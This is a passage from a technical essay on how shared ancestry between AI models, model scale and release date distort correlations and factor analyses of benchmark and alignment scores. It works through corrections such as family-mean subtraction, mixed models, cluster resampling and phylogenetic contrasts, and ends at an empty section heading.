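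The study's first component has an eigenvalue of 22.28, far above even the highest of these thresholds. Random differences between nine developers would almost never produce a component that large, so ancestry alone doesn't explain it. But the second component only just passed the corrected threshold for 24 independent models. Allowing for related models would probably raise that threshold enough to remove the weak evidence for a second factor.

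A developer-wide safety effort could still explain the first component. Suppose each developer puts the same amount of work into all 37 behaviours, this work accounts for 59% of the variance in every grade, and the remaining variance is uncorrelated across behaviours. Every pair of behaviours would then correlate at 0.59, and the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 36 × 0.59 = 22.2, almost exactly what Petrova and Burden found. Parallel analysis can't rule this out because it tests only whether a component is larger than chance would produce, and a component caused by safety effort would also pass that test.

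Mistral's three models ranked last, which fits this explanation. If developers made no difference, the probability that any of the three companies with three models each would fill the bottom three places would be about 1 in 675. The result does not show why Mistral's models scored low. They could have had less safety training or been less capable.

### The component that turned out to be Claude

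The same question comes up with capability tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a PCA of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the leading benchmarks. The second, which was borderline in a parallel analysis, had positive weights on agent tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights on two visual benchmarks and the hardest set of FrontierMath problems.

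The five models with the highest scores on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component may therefore mostly describe how the two companies' products differ, although an analyst who saw only the weights might conclude that skill as an agent comes at the expense of vision and mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic made Claude this way on purpose, by focusing on agentic coding, and treats this as slight evidence that broad ability depends on developers' choices.

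Epoch AI's treatment of missing scores may have strengthened this pattern, because it filled them in using the most similar models in the data. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are other Claude models, its filled-in scores will be typical of Claude, and the family will look more uniform than it is.

If one company's models are cautious and truthful and another's are permissive and less truthful, a factor analysis of alignment may produce a factor that combines caution with truthfulness. A researcher could then mistake a difference between developers for a psychological trait. Listing the models that score highest and lowest on each factor is a quick way to spot this. If these models come from one or two developers, the researcher should not name the factor after a psychological trait without further evidence.

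### The "lab signal"

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested whether models from the same developer resemble each other. The first version (February 2026) covered nine models and reported a persistent "lab signal" in their behaviour. The revised version covers 18 models from six developers and makes the narrower claim that developers' averages keep similar positions across behaviours, but that the developer is not the main source of differences between models.

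Each question is a short passage with blanks, and the model fills each blank by choosing one of five options. For one blank, the options are scored from 1 to 5 on a trait such as sycophancy or overconfidence. The other blanks are decoys to make the question's purpose less obvious. Because the scores are fixed in advance, no AI judge grades the answers, so a judge's preferences in grading can't produce the correlations, though AI judges did help select the questions.

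On 14 of the 18 scales, one end represents a clear failing. For each of these 14, Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers that had complete data. Anthropic came first or second on 13, and Meta came last on ten. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.527, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.49 between pairs of scales. This consistency didn't extend to the three scales of political or social outlook with complete data, where the rankings agreed no better than chance.

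The developer rankings could agree across scales even if developers made no difference. If someone divided the same models into five groups at random, and some models were worse on most scales, the group that happened to get the worst ones would keep coming last. A better test would be to reassign the models to developers at random many times and check whether the rankings agree more for the real groups than for the random ones. The 14 scales also overlap, since five measure forms of sycophancy and two measure false balance in opposite directions.

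Meta's position depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored much worse than Meta's other two. Without it, Meta would move from fifth place to third on emotional sycophancy and false balance, though it would remain last on three other scales. On false balance, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama did better than every Claude model in the study. Meta's three models also rank in the same order on all four scales for which Bosnjakovic lists their scores, with the 8B model always worst. In this family, at least, the failings seem to correlate across models as well as between developers, and model size may be one reason.

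In the published figures, the spread of developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the typical spread of models within a developer. With about three models per developer, this suggests ICCs of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 for this kind of test. For a correlation between two scales, 18 models in families of three would provide about as much information as 16 independent models if both ICCs were at the low end of that range, or about eight if both were at the high end.

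Bosnjakovic acknowledges that the p-values for differences between developers are too low, because each developer's hundreds of answers come from only three or four models. The developers' models also weren't matched for capability. Anthropic's included a flagship model, while Google's were mostly from its smaller Flash range. The "developer" variable also combines data, architecture, post-training and settings, so the study can't show which of these makes a company's models alike.

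### Thousands of models, few base models

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six capability benchmarks, offers a much larger sample. It had results for 4,576 models when its second version closed in March 2025. According to Kearns, it is probably the largest public database of its kind, and many academic studies use it.

But many of those models are variants of the same few base models. Jin and colleagues could trace 3,360 of them to a base model. Qwen2.5-14B alone had 332 descendants on the leaderboard, and the wider Qwen2.5 series had 796. If the ICCs for two benchmarks are both 0.7, a family of 332 models provides only about as much information as two independent models in a study of how abilities vary across base models. The same 332 models could be very useful for studying how fine-tuning changes Qwen2.5-14B.

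Pooling models from different families can also give misleading components. In Jin and colleagues' PCA of the whole leaderboard, three components captured nearly all of the variance, with 76% in the first. They then ran a separate PCA on the descendants of each of the eight most common base models. The descendants of five base models had nearly the same three-component structure. The descendants of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B had clearly different structures, which the pooled analysis had concealed. They also predicted missing scores for descendants of Qwen2.5-14B more accurately from that family alone than from the whole leaderboard.

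They treated the base model as a confounder, a common cause that affects all of a model's abilities, and controlled for it when looking for cause and effect among those abilities. In the descendants of four Llama and Qwen base models, they found a causal chain from general reasoning to instruction-following to mathematics. Part of this result depends on which base models they included. When they added Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first factor changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following. The link from instruction-following to mathematics was more stable.

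They also tested that second link by fine-tuning base models on the instructions from IFEval. Scores on hard mathematics problems rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama-3-8B stayed at 5%, although its IFEval score rose from 12% to 50%, and Gemma-2-9B fell from 13% to 12%. Better instruction-following may therefore improve mathematics in one family but not in another. If so, a single correlation across all the families would not accurately describe either one.

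## Correcting for shared ancestry

Corrections for shared ancestry range from simply discarding some models to elaborate methods that keep every model but require a family tree. They also measure different things, so two corrections can give opposite results on the same scores without either being wrong. In the examples below from Wang and colleagues' panel, a family means all the models from one developer.

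### One model per family

The researcher picks one model from each family and calculates the ordinary correlation. This assumes that the families are independent and that each chosen model represents its family well.

When researchers keep one model per developer, the result can depend heavily on which models they keep. Wang and colleagues' 18 models come from eight developers, and there are 108 ways to pick one model from each. Four of the developers have several models. If Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-nano, Nova-Pro and Mistral-Nemo are picked for those four, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety is −0.75. If Llama-3.3-70B, o3-mini, Nova-Lite and Mistral-Large are picked instead, it is +0.50. Researchers should therefore fix the rule for choosing models before they see the scores, or try every possible choice and report the spread of correlations.

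Averaging each family's scores avoids the choice and gives a correlation of −0.23 here. But that leaves only eight data points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.80 to +0.57.

### Subtracting family means

The researcher can instead subtract each family's average from its members' scores and correlate what is left. In the six-model example from the previous section, honesty and refusal correlated at 0.93 only because family B scored higher on both. After subtraction, both families have the same scores:

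| Model | Honesty | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 | −1 | +0.33 |
| A2, B2 | 0 | −0.67 |
| A3, B3 | +1 | +0.33 |

The products add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. The only information left about the difference between families is the two pairs of family averages, (2, 1.67) and (7, 6.67). Two points can only correlate at +1 or −1, so these data can't show whether more honest families generally refuse more.

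Subtraction removes one model's worth of information per family, so a family with a single model contributes nothing. In Wang and colleagues' panel, four of the eight developers drop out. The correlation within the other four is +0.11, with an interval of −0.53 to +0.67. That figure averages families that differ widely, from −1.00 among Meta's three models to +0.66 among OpenAI's six and +0.97 among Mistral's three. Without Meta, the average would be +0.58. A single within-family correlation is a poor summary if the relation really differs between families, though with so few models per family, some of these differences could be chance.

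Subtracting family averages also assumes that whatever a family shares affects every member equally. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) shows that subtraction removes all the dependence within a group only under this condition. Suppose a company's safety training raises its large model by 4 points on both honesty and refusal but its small model by only 1. Subtracting the average gain of 2.5 leaves +1.5 for the large model and −1.5 for the small one on both tests. Honesty and refusal are still perfectly correlated within the family because of the company's training.

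### Mixed models and two-level factor analysis

A mixed model estimates the relations between and within families together. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + family effect + the model's own deviation

With two tests, each family has two family effects and each model has two deviations, one for each test. The mixed model estimates one correlation between the family effects and another between the deviations.

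A mixed model can use families with a single model because it divides a score between the family and the model according to the ICC, the share of variance between families. If the ICC is 0.5 and a family's only model scores 3 points above average, the mixed model attributes 1.5 points to the family. If four models from one family average 3 points above, it attributes 2.4 points to the family, because four high scores are better evidence of a shared cause than one.

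This method assumes that family effects are independent draws from a bell curve, that all members of a family are equally related, and that the within-family correlation is the same in every family. The number of families also limits its precision. With eight families, an estimated correlation of 0.5 between family effects has an interval at least as wide as −0.32 to +0.89. A Bayesian version combines the data with prior assumptions, which can largely determine the answer.

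Two-level factor analysis extends this to many tests. It splits the variances and correlations into a part between families and a part within them, and fits separate factors to each. There could be one factor between developers, reflecting how much each invests in safety, and three within them. Running a factor analysis on family averages doesn't isolate the between-family part, because an average of three models still contains a third of the models' individual variance. If the ICC is 0.3, this individual variance contributes 0.7/3 = 0.23 of a total of 0.53, so 44% of the variance in the averages doesn't come from the families.

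Petrova and Burden's 24 models from nine developers allow at most eight components between developers and 15 within them, which is far too few to map the structure of 37 behaviours but enough for one useful test. If developers' overall safety effort produced the general component, and affected all of a developer's models equally, little of the component would remain within developers. By the approximation used earlier, noise alone would produce a largest within-developer eigenvalue of about 6.6, so a component with an eigenvalue near the original 22.28 would be easy to see. It would count against a uniform developer effect, but could still reflect differences in size among each developer's models.

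### Leaving out and resampling developers

Leaving out one developer at a time shows whether a single company is responsible for a correlation, but doesn't correct the correlation. In Wang and colleagues' panel, the rank correlation between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent robustness is +0.30, and it ranges from +0.03 to +0.48 depending on which developer is left out. The correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm is −0.33 and stays between −0.51 and −0.23. A correlation can persist whichever developer is left out and still be due to chance. With 19 models, the ordinary confidence interval around −0.33 includes zero.

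The same calculations give a standard error, known as the cluster jackknife:

standard error = √[(G − 1)/G × Σ(r without developer g − r)²]

In the jackknife formula, G is the number of developers. The ordinary correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across all 18 models is −0.16. Leaving out Meta's models changes it to +0.27, while leaving out any other developer's keeps it between −0.27 and −0.11. The jackknife standard error is 0.43, compared with about 0.25 if the 18 models were independent. Meta accounts for 89% of the sum in the formula, so the large standard error is mainly a warning about Meta's models.

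The cluster bootstrap resamples whole developers to imitate drawing a new set of companies. The researcher draws eight developers at random from the eight in the study, allowing repeats, includes all the models of each developer drawn, and recalculates the correlation. The middle 95% of many such results gives an interval. AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks correlate at 0.72 after adjustment for capability. Wang and colleagues worked through every possible draw and got an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 for this correlation, while Fisher's formula would give roughly 0.39 to 0.89.

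They call their interval descriptive rather than a calibrated test, which is sensible with eight developers. Any given developer is missing from about a third of the draws, so one unusual company can determine much of the interval. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that standard errors tend to be too small, sometimes much too small, when there are few groups. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, report that jackknife methods and new versions of the wild cluster bootstrap can be much more reliable when groups are few or uneven. The wild bootstrap keeps every developer in each draw but randomly flips the signs of all of a developer's prediction errors together. Eight developers allow only 256 patterns of flips, so this method can't make up for having so few developers.

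The researcher also has to choose a level for grouping models, such as the base model or the developer. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, grouping too finely produces too many false positives. Grouping too coarsely makes intervals unnecessarily wide and can also produce false positives when few groups remain. One cautious rule they describe is to use the level with the largest standard error.

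All these methods treat developers as independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, since it found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But these figures overstate how much the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Even unrelated forecasters would err in the same direction whenever something unlikely happened.

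### Felsenstein's contrasts on a four-model tree

Felsenstein's method keeps all the data and replaces the scores with differences that are independent of each other. If two models descend from the same base model, the difference between their scores must have arisen after they separated, in a part of their history that no other model shares.

Suppose two base models, A and B, each have two fine-tuned descendants, and the base models aren't in the study. The length of each branch in the family tree represents how much change to expect along it. The branches from the common starting point to each base model have length 4, and the branches from each base model to its descendants have length 1.

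| Model | Honesty | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 3 | 3 |
| B1 | 7 | 9 |
| B2 | 9 | 7 |

The ordinary correlation is 0.90. Felsenstein assumed that traits change by Brownian motion, a random walk in which the variance of the change is proportional to branch length. The calculation then works from the tips of the tree towards the root:

1. Subtract A1 from A2. The difference is 2 on both tests. The two branches between them have a total length of 2, so divide by √2 to get 1.41 and 1.41.
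2. Subtract B1 from B2. The differences are 2 and −2, which become 1.41 and −1.41.
3. Estimate each base model's scores by averaging its descendants. This gives 2 and 2 for A, and 8 and 8 for B.
4. Lengthen each base model's branch from 4 to 4.5, because an estimate from two descendants is uncertain.
5. Subtract A from B. The difference is 6 on both tests. The total branch length is 9, so divide by 3 to get 2 and 2.

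These three scaled differences are the independent contrasts. Their correlation uses the products directly, without subtracting an average, because the direction of each subtraction is arbitrary:

r = (2 − 2 + 4) / √(8 × 8) = 0.5

The differences within the two families cancel out, so the remaining correlation comes entirely from the one comparison between base models. The ordinary calculation gave that comparison much more weight because the difference between the base models affects all four scores. Four models give only three contrasts, far too few for a conclusion, but the same steps work on a tree of any size.

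### Regression with a relatedness matrix

Alan Grafen published a more flexible version in 1989. It uses generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows errors to be correlated. Regression estimates how much one score changes, on average, when another rises by one point. The formula is:

b = (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹X′V⁻¹y

Here y is the list of refusal scores. X has a column of ones and a column of honesty scores, and X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The result, b, contains the intercept and the slope. V is the relatedness matrix, which gives the variation each pair of models should share because of their common history. On the four-model tree, each model has 5 units of history, and models with the same base share 4 of them:

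| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

V⁻¹, the inverse of this matrix, reduces the weight of information that related models repeat. The slope is 0.5, the same as from the contrasts. If V had zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, the formula would become ordinary regression, with a slope of 0.9. Macklin-Cordes and Round explain that contrasts are a special case of this method and that the two give exactly the same results under Brownian motion on a tree whose branches always split in two.

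The data can help determine how strongly relatedness matters. The biologist Mark Pagel's λ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies all the off-diagonal entries of V. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives a slope of 0.79. Estimates of λ are unreliable with fewer than 20 models, so a small study should report results for several values of λ.

V can be built from known ancestry. A researcher could turn the parent–child links that Tamura and colleagues used to predict scores into a relatedness matrix. This is the inverse of a matrix with −1 for each linked pair, 0 for each unlinked pair, and each model's number of links plus 1 on the diagonal. For one parent with two children, this gives a correlation of 0.45 between the parent and each child and 0.20 between the children. A merged model has links to several parents. The added 1 is arbitrary and controls how quickly relatedness fades, so it needs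 the same kind of testing as λ.

The other source is measured similarity of outputs. From the models' continuations of the same short texts, Yax and colleagues calculated:

similarity = Σ(p₁ × p₂) / √(Σp₁² × Σp₂²)

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models produce a given continuation of a given text. Similarity is 1 if the probabilities are identical and 0 if the models never give the same continuation. If one model continues a text with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20%, and another uses each 50% of the time, their similarity on that text is 0.86. Yax and colleagues found that 128 texts with 32 continuations each were a good compromise between precision and the amount of sampling required.

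Measuring similarity between models can detect relations that family labels miss. Even within families, benchmark scores predicted from similarity correlated with actual scores at 0.64 on average. *LLM DNA* (2025) used behaviour to build a tree of 305 models, which grouped models of the same series and can reveal undocumented links. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) relates differences between two models' outputs to how often they give the same wrong answer to science questions.

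However, two unrelated models may produce similar text because both are very capable, so correcting for similarity would also remove some of the effect of capability. The texts used to measure similarity should also be unrelated to the behaviours under study. A researcher who measured similarity on responses to harmful requests, for example, would be using refusals to correct a correlation that involves refusals.

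### What linguists gain from trees

Linguists have tried most of these methods on much larger samples. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, analysed two supposed correlations in three ways: treating languages as independent, adding family effects, and adding a tree as well. The first correlation was between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds. The second was between using prefixes rather than suffixes and using prepositions rather than postpositions, which follow the noun.

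| Analysis | Speakers and sounds (1,182 languages) | Prefixes and prepositions (422 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages treated as independent | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Family effects: between families | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Family effects: within families | −0.07 | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) |
| Tree added: between families | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Tree added: changes along branches | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) |

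Including family effects was enough to show that the correlation between a language's number of speakers and its number of sounds holds between language families rather than within them. Jäger concludes that a third cause, probably geography and historical accident, produced this correlation. Family effects did not settle whether prefixes and prepositions are related within families. Only the analysis that used a family tree showed that languages moving towards prefixes also tend to move towards prepositions.

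The tree helps because family effects treat all members of a family as equally related, so they count Spanish as equally close to Greek and Portuguese. They also treat all families as equally old, even though the Mongolic languages separated 700 to 800 years ago and the Afro-Asiatic languages more than 10,000 years ago. Similarly, family effects would treat two light fine-tunes of one Qwen base model as no closer to each other than to a Qwen model trained from scratch.

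Jäger's tree considerably improved the fit of both analyses, even though it wrongly placed Greek next to the Germanic languages and split Afro-Asiatic into seven groups. A tree can therefore be a useful estimate of which languages should resemble each other even if parts of the history are wrong. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) handles the uncertainty by repeating its correlations on 1,000 likely family trees, and AI researchers could do the same with several plausible versions of V.

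Jäger also replaced Brownian motion with a random walk that pulls each trait back towards a typical value. Neither process obviously describes AI training, in which developers push models towards chosen targets. Branch lengths are also difficult to choose, because post-training uses much less computation than pre-training but can change instruction-following far more. One set of lengths may therefore not suit both knowledge and alignment tests.

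*Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) describes another test that would be useful for AI. It compares a statistical model in which pairs of traits evolve by the same rules in every language family with one in which each family has its own rules. If separate rules fit better, a single corrected correlation is misleading. But the paper's sample has 1,626 languages from 175 families and isolated languages, and no study of AI developers can come close to that.

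### What the corrections cannot fix

No published study appears to have applied phylogenetic regression to language models' scores. Tamura et al. and Yax et al. come closest, but both use relatedness to predict scores rather than to correct correlations between scores. We therefore don't know how well the method works on AI models.

A study of frontier models usually covers eight to twelve developers. Even with 12 independent developers, the correlation across developer averages would need to be at least about 0.57 for its confidence interval to exclude zero, so the study could reliably detect only a very strong relation. A better formula can make the interval more accurate, but making it much narrower requires more developers.

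A tree also can't represent merging or distillation fully, because one model can then inherit from several others. A network can represent these links if the researcher knows about them. Companies with closed models often don't disclose them, and measured similarity is less reliable for those models. Felsenstein's contrasts also assume that ancestors are extinct, but a study may include a base model such as Mistral 7B alongside its descendants. Generalised least squares can include an ancestor by giving it less history than its descendants.

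The most serious mistake would be to correct for something the study is trying to measure. If a government wants to know whether companies that train models to resist jailbreaks also train them to be honest, subtracting each developer's average would remove the differences between developers needed to answer the question. A relatedness matrix would give those differences less weight, which is right for estimating their uncertainty, but it would be wrong to then read a small slope as evidence that developer policy doesn't matter.

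### Choosing a correction

The choice should depend on the question:

| Question | Suitable analysis | What the data must include |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers that do well on one test do well on another? | Correlate developers' averages | As many developers as possible |
| Are two properties related among models from the same developer? | Subtract family means, or fit a mixed model | Several developers with at least three models each |
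| Do two properties change together as developers modify existing models? | Contrasts, or regression with V | Documented ancestry and many separate lines of descent |
| Do the same factors appear between and within families? | Two-level factor analysis | Dozens of families, most with several models |
| Does one company produce the result? | Leave out one developer at a time | At least three developers, preferably many more |

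With two dozen models from eight or nine developers, researchers can report the overall correlation, the correlation between developers' averages, and the correlation within developers. They can also report the range of results obtained by leaving out each developer in turn.

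## Separating scale and release date from the structure of abilities

Even models with no shared ancestry tend to rank in the same order across tests, because some are larger or newer than others. A larger model trained on more text usually scores higher in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Later models also benefit from better data and training methods. If a sample includes models of different sizes or release dates, a general factor may therefore reflect scale or date rather than an ability.

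If ten tests each correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of model size and have nothing else in common, any two of them will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The first principal component will explain 68% of the variance, and an analyst who left size out of the table would report a strong general factor.

Release date has the same effect, and the formula that splits a correlation into between-family and within-family parts also works for years. If differences between years make up 80% of the variance in each of two tests, and both tests rise together from year to year, the tests will correlate at 0.8 even if they are unrelated among models of the same year. In a sample where differences between years make up only 20%, the correlation will be 0.2.

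Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some pairs had only five models in common. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. For example, METR's Time Horizons, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

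### Three factors, then one

The first factor analyses of language models did not adjust for size or date. Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors from the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) for 31%, and reasoning for 17%. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as they had expected with so few models.

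The models ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, and the logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.49 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. If size were the only link between two factors, their correlation would equal the product of their correlations with size. For comprehension and reasoning, that product is 0.36, and the actual correlation was 0.51. The product is 0.34 for comprehension and language modelling, compared with an actual 0.43, and 0.25 for language modelling and reasoning, compared with an actual 0.22. Size could therefore explain most of the overlap between the factors.

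The factors also depend on very few models. In the published factor scores, two successive versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model account for 78% of the variance in reasoning, and the smallest InstructGPT model accounts for 56% of the variance in language modelling. A Bayesian analysis gave similar factors, but it used the same 29 models, so it couldn't show whether the same factors would appear without those three models.

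*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a general factor in a much larger sample. According to Kearns, for the version published in 2024, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed redundant ones until 591 remained. They first tried separate factors for abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. In their final model, every test loaded on the general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, and a narrower factor covered reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. According to Krakauer, they concluded that it reflects achievement rather than intelligence.

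Model size explained 25% of the variance in that general factor. If size affects the scores only through the factor, removing the effect of size would lower the factor's share of the variance from 66% to about 59%. Parameter count therefore leaves most of the factor unexplained, though it is an incomplete measure of scale because it ignores the amount of training data.

### From benchmark scores to a scaling law

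A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. For models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, it usually takes this form:

log(error) ≈ β log(C) + α

C is training compute, the number of calculations used in training. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The slope β and the starting level α differ between model families, and most open families have only three to five sizes, so researchers can't estimate either value well.

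*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to combine model families in one analysis. An observational scaling law relates scale, a few underlying capabilities and test performance, and is fitted to existing models. The paper derives the law in three steps, using 77 base models from 21 families.

PCA on eight benchmarks replaced each model's eight scores with three component scores, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the three together explained about 97%. The second was interpreted as reasoning, because it emphasises mathematics and code, and the third as programming.

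**From components to compute.** Within each family f, a component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S ≈ θ_f log(C) + ν_f

Here θ_f is how fast the family gains capability as compute grows, and ν_f is its starting level. Each family has its own values because some families use compute much more efficiently than others. Phi-2 and Pythia-12B took almost the same compute to train, but Phi-2 scores 58% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, while Pythia-12B scores 26%, about what guessing would give. Part of Phi-2's advantage comes from training on text that other models generated, and the estimate of its training compute doesn't include the compute used to generate that text.

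For the first component, the straight lines explained over 90% of the variance within families. With so few sizes, however, a straight line can fit almost this well even when the scores rise unevenly. If a family has three evenly spaced sizes, and the score rises by 0.2 from the first to the second and by 0.8 from the second to the third, a straight line still explains 89% of the variance.

**From components to a new task.** The last step combines the components into one number, P, and converts it to an accuracy between 0 and 1:

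P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−P))

The values of β and α are the same for every family, so all the families share one curve from capability to accuracy, but each has its own line from compute to capability. Substituting the second step into the third gives P = w_f log(C) + b_f, which is an ordinary scaling law for a single family.

For a word-unscrambling task, the fitted equation for the Llama-2 family is P = 2.00 log₁₀(C) − 6.11, with C in units of 10²¹ calculations. Llama-2-7B used 84 units, so P is −2.26 and the predicted accuracy is 9%. Llama-2-70B used 840 units, and its predicted accuracy is 44%. If the components of a model from another family predict 22%, that model's "Llama-2-equivalent" compute is about 264 units, roughly three times what Llama-2-7B used. This last step needs only benchmark scores, so it also works for closed models such as GPT-4, whose developers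 don't disclose their compute.

### What the scaling laws predicted

Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and used it to predict the scores of the other 30. The tasks included some on which earlier researchers had seen ability appear suddenly at a certain scale, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions from the three components were much more accurate than those from compute alone, and the apparent jumps were smooth S-shaped curves.

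They also published their equations in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B. The predictions were reasonably accurate, though somewhat off for school mathematics problems that the models answered without writing out their reasoning. This is strong evidence that the equations didn't merely fit quirks of the first 77 models.

The evidence on agents is weaker. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict the performance of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark, and of only GPT-4 on another. When they held out a fifth of the models on the first benchmark, their predictions were somewhat too low.

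Twelve models, chosen as whole families to cover the range of the three components, predicted the effect of prompting methods about as well as all 47 did. This is useful for anyone who can test only a few models, but the choice of models matters, since randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 20 models. A set large enough to fit a curve when the three components are already known may also still be too small to show how many components there are.

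### Why prediction does not identify abilities

Children's shoe sizes predict their reading scores because both rise with age. Similarly, a component can predict performance on a new task because both rise with model scale, and the prediction will be accurate as long as that continues.

The equations would also work equally well with different components, just as rotated and unrotated factors reproduce the same correlations. If P = 2S₁ + S₂, an analyst could define U = S₁ + S₂ and V = S₁ − S₂ and write P = 1.5U + 0.5V, but neither U nor V could be labeled "reasoning" as S₂ was. Ruan and colleagues tried a method that allows only positive weights. It produced different components, some of which were correlated with one another, and these also rose smoothly with compute.

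The fitted weights can be hard to interpret too. For three-digit subtraction, the equation gives a weight of about +34 to XWinograd, a multilingual set of pronoun puzzles, and −8 to Winogrande, a similar set in English. The negative weight doesn't mean that understanding English pronouns makes a model worse at subtraction. When benchmarks are closely correlated, many combinations of weights predict almost equally well, so the size of one weight is weak evidence of what the task requires. The same caution applies to the finding that programming drives agent performance, which comes from weights fitted to about two dozen models.

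Two or three components generally predicted better than one, so a single number misses something useful. This could be a distinct ability or a difference between families. Fourteen of the 77 models come from families trained specially on code, and the "programming" component may partly separate them from the rest, much as Epoch AI's second component separated Claude from OpenAI's models.

### Does the general factor disappear when size is included?

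Kearns tested how much model size explains the correlations between tasks, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from the reasoning benchmark BBH. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve relating each task's scores to parameter count and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the variance to 49%. Size therefore explains part of the correlation between tasks, but a large first component remains after controlling for it.

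The thesis nevertheless concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. That conclusion comes from comparing an ordinary factor analysis with what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, in which size influences the factors. The structured model also changes the scores themselves, with a logit transformation:

transformed score = log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

Here c is the score expected from guessing. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale. On a task with two options, it makes a rise from 95% to 99% count for more than a rise from 75% to 90%. Kearns also ran the analysis with the transformation but without size, which makes it possible to tell the two changes apart:

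| Scores | Size included | Largest factor | Second factor | Other three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| Transformed | No | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% | 36% | 23% |

The percentages are shares of the variance that the factors explain together. Transforming the scores splits the dominant factor, while adding model size changes almost nothing. The results therefore show that the dominant factor depends on the scale of the scores, but they don't show that it represents model size. The split doesn't rule out a general ability, because a broader factor could underlie several correlated ones.

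Adding size to the transformed analysis also made the fit slightly worse, with the CFI falling from 0.984 to 0.978 and the RMSEA rising from 0.062 to 0.068. But the Bayesian information criterion and AIC, a similar measure, both improved. These improvements are good evidence that size helps predict the scores, but they don't show that the general factor is unreal.

Kearns's other argument is based on predicting new tasks. The structured model's average error on 19 held-out tasks was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for PCA, and it did better on 12 of them. But the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one task, working out when events happened, accounts for 70% of it. The significance test treats the two sets of errors as separate samples. Comparing the methods task by task is more suitable, but doing so with the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18,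 also not significant.

A general factor may be real even if it correlates with model size, because larger models may have more of a general ability that raises all their scores. In that case, controlling for size also removes some of the variation in that ability. Researchers can partly test this explanation, because it predicts that each test's correlation with size will be proportional to its loading on the general factor. If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the factor correlates with size at 0.6, the tests should correlate with size at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. If the actual correlations are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, size must affect at least some of the tests in another way.

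### Has the general factor weakened over time?

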